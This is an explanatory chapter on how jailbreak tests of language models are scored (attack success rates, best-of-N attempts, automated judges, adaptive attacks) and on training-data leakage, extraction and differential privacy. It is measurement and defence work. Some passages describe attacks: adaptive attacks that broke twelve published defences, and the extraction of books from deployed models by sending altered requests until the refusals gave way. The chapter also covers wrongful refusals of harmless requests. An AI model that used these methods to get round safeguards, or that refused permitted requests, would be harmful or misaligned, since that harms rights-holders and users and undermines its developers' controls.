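Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy are comparable only if they refer to the same distance. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model on RobustBench scores 75.28% under attacks that can shift every number in the image by up to 8/255, which allows a total L2 distance of about 1.74. The best LipNeXt model has a higher certified accuracy, 81.7%, but only for L2 changes of up to 0.14, about a twelfth of that distance.

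## Robustness of language models and how attack tests are scored

A distance limit works for images because a small enough change leaves the right answer the same. In text, a two-word change can reverse the meaning, as with "release the payment" and "do not release the payment", while a fraudster can ask for the same scam email in two messages that hardly share a word. A customer who attacks the bank's assistant also has no original message to stay close to, so testers have no x to measure from. They also have no single correct y, because the assistant can answer most questions acceptably in many ways.

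### What replaces the distance

Testers of language models define robustness by what the model must not do. They start from a policy, such as that a bank's assistant must not help anyone defraud customers. They then derive from it forbidden outcomes that are specific enough to check, such as a usable message that impersonates the bank. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, classifies each response as a forbidden outcome or not. The attacker gets a budget, such as 100 attempts per goal or a sum of money.

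Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, combine these elements in what they call a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a success criterion s, a distribution of harmful goals, and conditions on what the attacker knows and can do. Testers want to estimate α, the probability that an attack on a goal from this distribution succeeds according to s. Applying s exactly would require a perfect expert to rule on every response, so testers usually rely on a judge J, which makes mistakes.

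The attacker here is the user, who tries to make the model break its policy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call this jailbreaking and distinguish it from prompt injection, which includes instructions that a third party plants in a document or web page.

### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, or ASR. For n goals:

ASR = (1/n) × [A(g₁) + … + A(gₙ)]

A(g) is 1 if the attack on goal g counts as successful and 0 if it doesn't. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the attack success rate is normally a share of goals, not a share of attacks as its name suggests. If the attacker makes several attempts at each goal, the evaluator has to decide how to combine their results into one A(g).

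Suppose the bank tries ten goals 20 times each, and the judge flags eight of the 200 responses: five for one goal, two for another and one for a third. The success rate depends on how these responses are counted. Counting single attempts gives a rate of 4%. If one flagged response is enough to count a goal as reached, the rate is 30%. If a goal counts only when at least half its attempts are flagged, the rate is zero.

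Published comparisons have mixed these rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for its own method on one model and 31% for an older rival. The new method drew 392 responses per goal and kept the most promising one, while the rival drew only one. The study credited the gain to its sampling settings. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, they found that most of the gain came from trying many times. The sampling settings hardly changed the success rate of a single attempt, except at the most random settings. They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, to one of the models that an earlier study had found safest. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

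The choice of goals also matters. Those 160 requests came from the same earlier study and were written to violate large providers' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that the policy plainly allowed. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category and presented them as a failure of the models' safeguards.

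Even two sets of clearly harmful requests can give different results. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested one model on requests from two public collections, using the same nine families of attack and the same judge. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of the time on one collection and 42.8% on the other. Adjusting for the mix of topics reduced the gap to 11.4 points, which could be due to chance.

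### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in N = 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After 300 attempts it is about 95%. A model that refuses a forbidden request 99 times out of 100 therefore offers little protection against an attacker who can automate repeated attempts.

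The formula applies to one goal. It can give a badly wrong result if a tester uses the average p for a set of goals, because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose the average is 1% and an attacker makes 100 attempts at each goal. If every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, the attacker reaches 63% of the goals. If half of them have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the attacker reaches 43%. If one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do, the attacker reaches 1%, however many attempts they make.

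Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N they derive:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − c × N^(−a)

Here c and a are constants that the tester estimates from a smaller experiment. When more goals have a success probability close to zero, a is smaller and the rate climbs more slowly. With a = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken goals unbroken.

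Using 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction. A simple baseline was off by about 12 points. The method's constants hold only for one combination of attack, model, judge and goals. Feng and colleagues also show that an attack that was weaker than another on a single attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks, or of the models they target, therefore needs to state the number of attempts.

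### What a clean test can show

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts at a goal would be more likely than not to succeed at least once.

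If no harm occurs in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and excluding one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's comparison has 2,100 items. A few hundred clean trials are good evidence against a harm that occurs once in a hundred attempts, but weak evidence against much rarer harms.

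All of this assumes that the trials are independent. One common reason the assumption fails is that testers write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that resists one prompt will probably resist others from the same template. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Three hundred prompts then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to somewhat over 3%. Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.

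Messages are also not independent when the attacker learns from the replies. If an expert sends 300 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is safe, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list would provide about a harm at a rate of one in a thousand. But if the campaign would also have succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure is very weak evidence that the model is safe. Testers can only learn the success rate against unsafe models by trying the procedure on a model known to be unsafe, and according to Kaur, laboratories almost never report the result.

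In deployment, attempts may be even less independent. A model running without randomness may give the same answer to the same message every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. A bank may close an account after ten suspicious messages. The formula for 100 attempts then overstates what one customer can do, unless that customer has ten accounts.

### Automated judges

People can't read tens of thousands of responses, so most studies use a language model to judge them. Bin Safi gave eight of these judges the same 900 responses and the same instructions to label each one as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share labelled as compliance, which most papers would publish as the attack success rate, ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across the judges.

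Three small judges caused most of the spread. They tended to label compliant answers as evasions, particularly answers framed as a story or a historical account. On a second set of 900 responses, one of them found no compliance at all, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the items because so many were plain refusals. A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate without ever detecting what it is supposed to count. Without those three, the highest rate on the first set was still about twice the lowest. Bin Safi has no established correct labels, so the comparison measures disagreement, not error. On a small sample, human annotators found more compliance than the reference judge (27.1% against 16.5%).

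Judges can also flag harmless responses as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, about 22%, though its text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. On a balanced selection of these responses, four other judges did little better than chance. The study left out the responses that the first judge had passed as safe, most of which were probably easy refusals, so its results don't mean that judges are right only half the time in general.

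False alarms matter most when the attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a model never complies, but a judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the errors are independent, then after 100 attempts per goal, the judge will have flagged at least one response for about 63% of the goals, and the model will appear to have failed on all of those. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar effect in one comparison, where an attack that draws a very large number of responses had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

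Other research finds that judges react to features that should not matter. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) changed the style of harmful responses, and the share that judges missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a rule-based judge agreed with judges based on language models only slightly more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.13.

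Some disagreements come from the policy, so a better judge would not settle them. In one of Bin Safi's examples, a model is asked how to steal card data and explains how to protect it. Counting such replies as evasions instead of refusals raised one judge's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a response as harmful if the model tries to comply, even if its instructions would not work. That is a reasonable measure of whether the model obeys its policy, but it gives little information about how much the response would actually help a criminal.

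### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Both rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which rules out setting one attempt against the best of 392. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own quantity. Using the same judge throughout does not ensure this, as their formula for the expected rate shows:

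expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags as successful. In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate, α = 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, which gives an expected measured success rate of 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives 60%. The measured rates would therefore differ by 14 points even though the systems are equally unsafe.

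A judge's error rates can differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two kinds of judge often mistook one model's way of declining for compliance, but rarely did so with other models. If testers know both error rates for each system, they can solve the formula for α and correct the result. That requires human labels for every system and every attack, and studies rarely report them.

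Few published rates meet these conditions, so comparisons across papers are mostly unreliable. Comparisons within one study are more reliable if the study used the same goals, number of attempts and aggregation method throughout, and checked the judge's accuracy on each system. Even when a rate doesn't meet these conditions, a single successful attack shows that the failure is possible, provided that a person has read the response and confirmed that it breaks the policy.

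### Adaptive evaluation

A defence can also score well because the test attacks were old. Many developers test against a fixed list of published jailbreaks, and some train on similar lists. In an adaptive attack, the tester adjusts the attack in response to the particular defence, as a determined attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop planted instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, and none withstood the tests. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks the automated scoring counted as successes had actually worked.

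Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. A defence that withstands automated attacks may therefore still fail against a persistent person. Because the comparison is between a crowd and one program, it doesn't show that a typical person outperforms the program. The gap does show that testers of language models lack an equivalent of AutoAttack, the standard set of automated attacks on image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues note that automated attacks on image models have long done better than people, whereas those on text remain slow and unreliable.

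Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure, so they warn against using their results to rank the defences. They gave the attackers ample computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A defence that takes a week of expert work to break may still be worth having for a bank, but a 90% success rate doesn't measure how long the attack took.

### The cost of a success

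Some testers now report what a successful attack costs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, gives this figure for four leading models. The group looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological or cyber threats. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, built from a set of more than 60 publicly documented techniques.

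| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These figures make the difference between models easier to grasp than a success rate would, and the goals and attempts were the same for all four. The last two costs apply only to this search, and someone with a new technique might succeed for much less. FAR.AI calls the test "a floor, not a ceiling". Readers also can't apply the 3/n rule to the 1,500 failed attacks to conclude that the true rate is below 0.2%, because the attacks use a limited set of techniques and experts chose a third of them.

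Developers also pay outsiders to find failures, and the rules of these programs affect which failures are counted. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. Reports that outside text can hijack an agent qualify only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This rule filters out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

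### Wrongful refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also need to measure the wrongful refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Kaur mentions XSTest, a test set for this purpose that contains 250 safe prompts.

If the bank's assistant answers all 250 prompts, the same arithmetic as for clean tests gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.2% on its wrongful refusal rate. With 100,000 harmless messages a day, that would still allow up to 1,200 wrongful refusals daily, while the bank might face only a handful of real attacks.

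The trade-off is clearest in filters. A filter scores each message and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more messages from honest customers. Nasr and colleagues found that many attacks that got past filters looked harmless out of context, and that catching them would have caused many more false alarms on ordinary text. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

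Poorly chosen goals can hide this drawback or even make it improve the score. On the list with the dating-app question, a model counts as broken unless it refuses to give the tips. A developer who trained against such a list would lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse questions that its own policy allows.

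## Confidentiality of the training data

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data even if it resists every jailbreak and the records themselves are stored securely.

### How weights store a record

Training can lower the average loss by adjusting the weights to capture a pattern that many records share, such as the usual form of a complaint, or to raise the probability of one particular record.

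Suppose the bank trains its assistant on old chats, one of which contains a customer's name and eight-digit account number. Each time the training program processes this chat, it changes the weights so that those digits become a little more probable after her name. A language model's probability for a sequence is the product of its probabilities for each token. If each digit is one token, a model with no information about the account number gives it a probability of 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. If training has raised the probability of each digit to 0.9, the full account number has a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

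*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually can't find where or how a model stores a particular piece of training data. The bank therefore could not look the number up in the model and delete it. Models also store some texts much more fully than others. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that larger models memorise more, and so do models whose training data repeats a text many times. But a text need not be very common to be memorised. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), which studies the open Pythia models, has a separate category for memorised sequences that occur at most five times.

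Researchers distinguish several kinds of leak:

- Memorisation means that a model gives a specific training sequence an unusually high probability.
- Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised sequence.
- Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data.
- Reconstruction means working out the contents of a record, in full or in part. Extraction is the most direct way to do it. In attribute inference, an attacker who already has most of a record works out a missing field.

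*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leak, and attribute inference and extraction as stronger attacks. Membership alone can be sensitive. If the bank trains a model only on customers who have missed loan payments, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns that the neighbour has missed payments.

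### Membership inference as a game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker:

1. The challenger picks a random half of a pool of records and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, they draw a record from the training half (a member). On tails, they draw one from the other half (a non-member).
3. The attacker receives the record and some access to the model.
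4. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member".

Because the halves are random, the record alone doesn't show which half it came from. An attacker who ignores the model is right half the time, and any reliable improvement must come from information in the model.

Membership inference attacks usually rely on the loss, which training lowers for texts in the training data ("members"). The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the loss falls below a fixed threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this causes many false alarms because some texts are easy for any model to predict. For example, a chat containing only "thanks, bye" has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data.

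Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. In its strong form, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and notes the loss that each gives. The attacker then computes:

Λ = P(observed loss, if the record was in) / P(observed loss, if the record was out)

A large Λ means that the target model's loss on the record is much more typical of reference models trained on that record than of those trained without it. The easy chat no longer causes a false alarm, because its loss is low in both groups and Λ stays near 1.

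### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose one attack on the bank's model flags 55% of members and 45% of non-members, while a second flags 10% of members and no non-members. If members and non-members are equally common, both attacks are right 55% of the time. Anyone the first attack flags has only a 55% chance of being a member. The second attack misses most members, but it reveals with certainty that the people it flags were in the training data.

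Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack catches) at a fixed low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags), such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and LiRA was ten times as powerful.

Low false-positive rates matter even more outside the game, where members are usually rare. Suppose a blackmailer tests 100,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly flags about 1,000 people. Even if it caught all 100 members, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

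Many papers also report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Like average accuracy, it can be near chance even when the attack identifies a small group of records almost with certainty.

### Membership tests on language models

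Many published tests on language models have broken the rule that the two halves must be alike. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of this benchmark's members at a 5% false-positive rate. The program could do this without querying the model because it only had to tell old articles from new ones.

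Wang and colleagues got a cleaner split between members and non-members by using a copy of the model saved partway through training. Developers feed data to a model in random order, so the data used before that point (members) and after it (non-members) come from the same distribution. On this split, six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than chance. At a 1% false-positive rate, they identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of members, while guessing would identify 1%.

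All six were cheap attacks that train no reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether an expensive attack would do better. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. Each model learned from a random half of a pool of up to 100 million examples, and each run of LiRA used 128 reference models. In the main experiment, the amount of training text grew with the size of the model, and each model went through its data once:

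| Parameters (millions) | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.683 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

The strong attack clearly beats chance, but its AUC stays below 0.7 and doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. Repeating the training data helps the attacker. When a 44-million-parameter model trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Longer examples and those seen late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

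Hayes and colleagues then examined the 1,000 examples that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data. Only 713 were in it, and none of those was practical to extract. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Testing for membership inference is therefore a poor substitute for testing for extraction, and vice versa.

These results are fairly reassuring for text that a large model trains on only once, because an attacker would have to train scores of similar models and would still often be wrong. They are less reassuring for a bank that fine-tunes an existing model on a few thousand of its own chats, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over the data. Hayes and colleagues also tested no model larger than about a billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

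Membership is also harder to define for text. A non-member may overlap heavily with the training data, and a paraphrase of a member may keep the sensitive content without matching the original string (*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, 2026). If a customer's account number appeared in a slightly different chat in the training data, correctly classifying the tested chat as a non-member would not help that customer.

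### Extraction and lucky guesses

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard extraction test. Researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50. A match may not show memorisation, because some continuations are easy to guess.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model reproduces text from its training data and how often it reproduces text it has never seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 passages from articles newer than that data. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, while the calibrated rate for unseen text was 1.84%.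 About a quarter of the apparent extraction could therefore be text that was predictable rather than memorized. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

Memorised text can also be too improbable to extract by sampling. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage in the newer book. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. For a sequence with a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe. But someone who holds the weights can compute the probability of any sequence directly, and so can check a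 guess without sampling.

### Books from deployed models

Companies use refusals and filters to stop their deployed models from reciting training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave the model the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and then repeatedly asked it to go on. Two models refused at first, but the researchers got around this by sending many altered versions of the request. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

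| Model | Share of the first *Harry Potter* book recovered | Refusals to get round at the start | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table shows the best single runs, with settings that Ahmed and colleagues tuned separately for each model, so it doesn't rank the models by how much they memorise. Most runs on the 13 books tested recovered 10% of the text or less. Extraction failed on all four models for the control, a novel from July 2025 that was too new to be in their training data.

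GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text by starting again from the opening of each chapter and retrying after refusals. A refusal is therefore not evidence that the text is missing from the model's weights.

The experiment shows that weights can hold very long texts and that safeguards on deployed products can fail to prevent their extraction, but it does not measure how often private records can be extracted. Published novels are not secret, and popular books probably occur many times in training data, whereas a customer's chat may occur once. Earlier attacks are more relevant to the bank's concern. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* reports that outsiders with only query access have extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some of them rare and sensitive.

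Lawyers disagree over whether a model that can reproduce a book contains a copy of it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, then under appeal, that memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright. In its report on *VaultGemma* (2025), Google denies that a model "contains" its training data and says it can statistically generate some of that data. The distinction matters little for confidentiality, because a customer is harmed either way if a stranger can obtain her account number from the model.

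### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits all attacks at once, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

This means that adding or removing any one record can change the probability of any result, here the finished set of weights, by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. (This ε is unrelated to the distance limit for adversarial examples.) A small ε means that the bank would have been almost as likely to get the same model if a given customer had never had an account.

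The value of ε limits how confident an attacker can become in the membership game. If ε = 2 and δ is small enough to ignore, any model the attacker sees is at most e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely with the record as without it. An attacker who starts with even odds therefore ends with odds of at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%.

For the true-positive rate, let S be all the models on which the attacker would answer "member". If the record was absent, the chance of landing in S is the false-positive rate, say 1%. If it was present, the chance is at most 7.39 × 1%, so the attacker catches at most about 7.4% of members. The same arithmetic for other values gives:

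| ε | Highest probability of membership, from even odds | Most members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall well short of them. At ε = 8, the theorem by itself rules out almost nothing. The bounds also depend on the starting odds. If only one candidate in a thousand is a member, an attack at ε = 2 can raise the probability of membership from 0.1% to at most about 0.7%.

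*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists the features that make the definition useful: the guarantee holds for every dataset and whatever the attacker already knows, and nothing anyone does with the weights afterwards can weaken it. The guarantee weakens, however, when the bank reuses a record. By the simplest rule, the values of ε add up, so a bank that retrains on the same records every month at ε = 2 can promise only ε = 24 for the year. More careful accounting gives a lower total.

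Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning general facts. If the classifier learns that customers of a certain shop often gamble, someone can use that to guess that a particular customer gambles, even if that customer's record was never in the training data.

### Training with noise

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with a modified training algorithm called DP-SGD. For each update of the weights, the program does the following:

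1. Pick a random batch of records.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record, meaning the change in the weights that would lower the loss on it.
3. Shrink any gradient whose length exceeds a limit C down to that limit. This is called clipping.
4. Add up the gradients, add normally distributed noise in proportion to C, and divide by the batch size.
5. Update the weights with the result.

With clipping, even a very unusual record can move the sum by no more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. The random batches also help because the attacker can't tell which updates used the record. An accounting program adds up the possible leakage over all the updates and calculates ε for a chosen δ.

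Private training works best with very large batches because the combined signal from the records grows with the batch, but the noise doesn't. It therefore takes a lot of computation.

### VaultGemma and the price of privacy

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in 2025. Its developers used DP-SGD from the start of training, with batches of about 518,000 sequences and 100,000 updates. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the worked example above applies to it, but only for its unit of protection.

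That unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers packed documents into these sequences, so one sequence may contain several short documents, and a long document may span many sequences. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. By the simple rule, a sequence that occurs seven times has a joint guarantee of only ε = 14, which allows near certainty. The guarantee is similarly weak for a person whose details fill dozens of web pages. The bank would do better to treat all of a customer's payments and chats as one unit, although keeping the same ε would then require more noise or less data from each customer.

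Google ran the 50-token test on VaultGemma with about a million training samples, counting close matches as well as exact ones. It found no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model without the guarantee had memorised a detectable amount.

The privacy guarantee considerably reduced VaultGemma's performance. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size without the guarantee, and with OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured what percentage of the factual claims in the models' own writing were correct.

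| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| Factual claims about AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual claims about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

VaultGemma's developers consider it comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Its largest drop in this table is on trivia, perhaps because rare facts appear in only a few documents and the noise hides such facts. Some of the difference may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than from privacy.

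A less demanding alternative is to add noise only when training an existing model further on private data. The VaultGemma report warns that this protects only the new data, and that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security. It might be a sensible compromise if the bank mainly wants to protect its customers' chats and leaves the supplier to protect the web text.

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* makes a different objection, that DP-SGD defends against an attacker who holds the weights, while users of most deployed models see only outputs. On this view, the developer accepts the drawbacks of DP-SGD to prevent an attack that may never happen. The objection is reasonable for a model that stays on the bank's servers, but it fails if somebody steals the weights, and it doesn't apply to VaultGemma, whose weights Google published.

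Researchers can also audit a private procedure by attacking it and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), the claimed ε was 1 and the highest audited value was 0.131. The procedure only chose a mixture of public datasets, so the result may not apply to training a whole model. The audit gives a lower limit on ε and the proof gives an upper one, as attacks and certificates do for robustness. A large gap may mean the proven limit is higher than necessary or the attack was weak.

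### Unlearning

A customer may ask a bank to delete her data after the bank has used them to train a model. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if a record had never been in its training data. Developers can do this exactly by retraining the model from scratch without the record. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard but considers it far too expensive for modern language models. Retraining a small fraud classifier overnight may be affordable, however.

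For large models, researchers use approximate unlearning methods. A common one trains the model to increase its loss on the records to be forgotten, while continuing ordinary training on other data so that the model stays useful. The TOFU benchmark tests such methods by training a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, making it unlearn some of the authors, and comparing it with a model never trained on them.

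Approximate unlearning often hides information without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when testers rephrased a question, translated it or added a jailbreak. Shkabrii and Plant (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, report that poisoned training examples can remain statistically detectable after unlearning. They propose a method that weakens the link between the tokens to be forgotten and the model's internal representations. They also prove a bound relating this link to the model's ability to reproduce the tokens. This method targets the stored information more directly than raising the loss does, but the bound does not prove that the model is the same as one retrained without the record.

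Developers sometimes check unlearning with membership inference, counting the deletion as a success if the attack can no longer identify the deleted record. But the low-compute attacks in Wang and colleagues' test could hardly identify training records even without any unlearning. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of deletion, and developers would first need to show that the attack worked on the record before they deleted it.

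Even exact retraining removes the influence of only one record. The customer's account number may also appear in a chat with her husband, which stays in the training data. If the bank shared the old model with a supplier, the supplier's copy still holds the record. If a stranger has already extracted the number, retraining can't make it secret again, so the bank would have to give her a new one.

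## Confidentiality of the model and of the data it handles in use

Even a system that leaks none of its training data has other information to keep confidential. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists a model's weights, the algorithms behind it, users' inputs and the model's outputs alongside the training data. The system prompt also belongs on the list, as does hidden reasoning, the text that some models produce before an answer and that the provider doesn't show the user.

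| Secret | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Competitors, criminals, foreign intelligence services | Run the model without paying and without its owner's restrictions |
| Training methods | Competitors and states that build their own models | Improve those models without repeating the research |
| Hidden reasoning | Competitors | Train another model to reason in the same way |
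| System prompt | Fraudsters, rival businesses | Learn which rules to get round, or copy the product |
| Conversations | Thieves, blackmailers | Exploit what customers have disclosed |

### Copying a model through its answers

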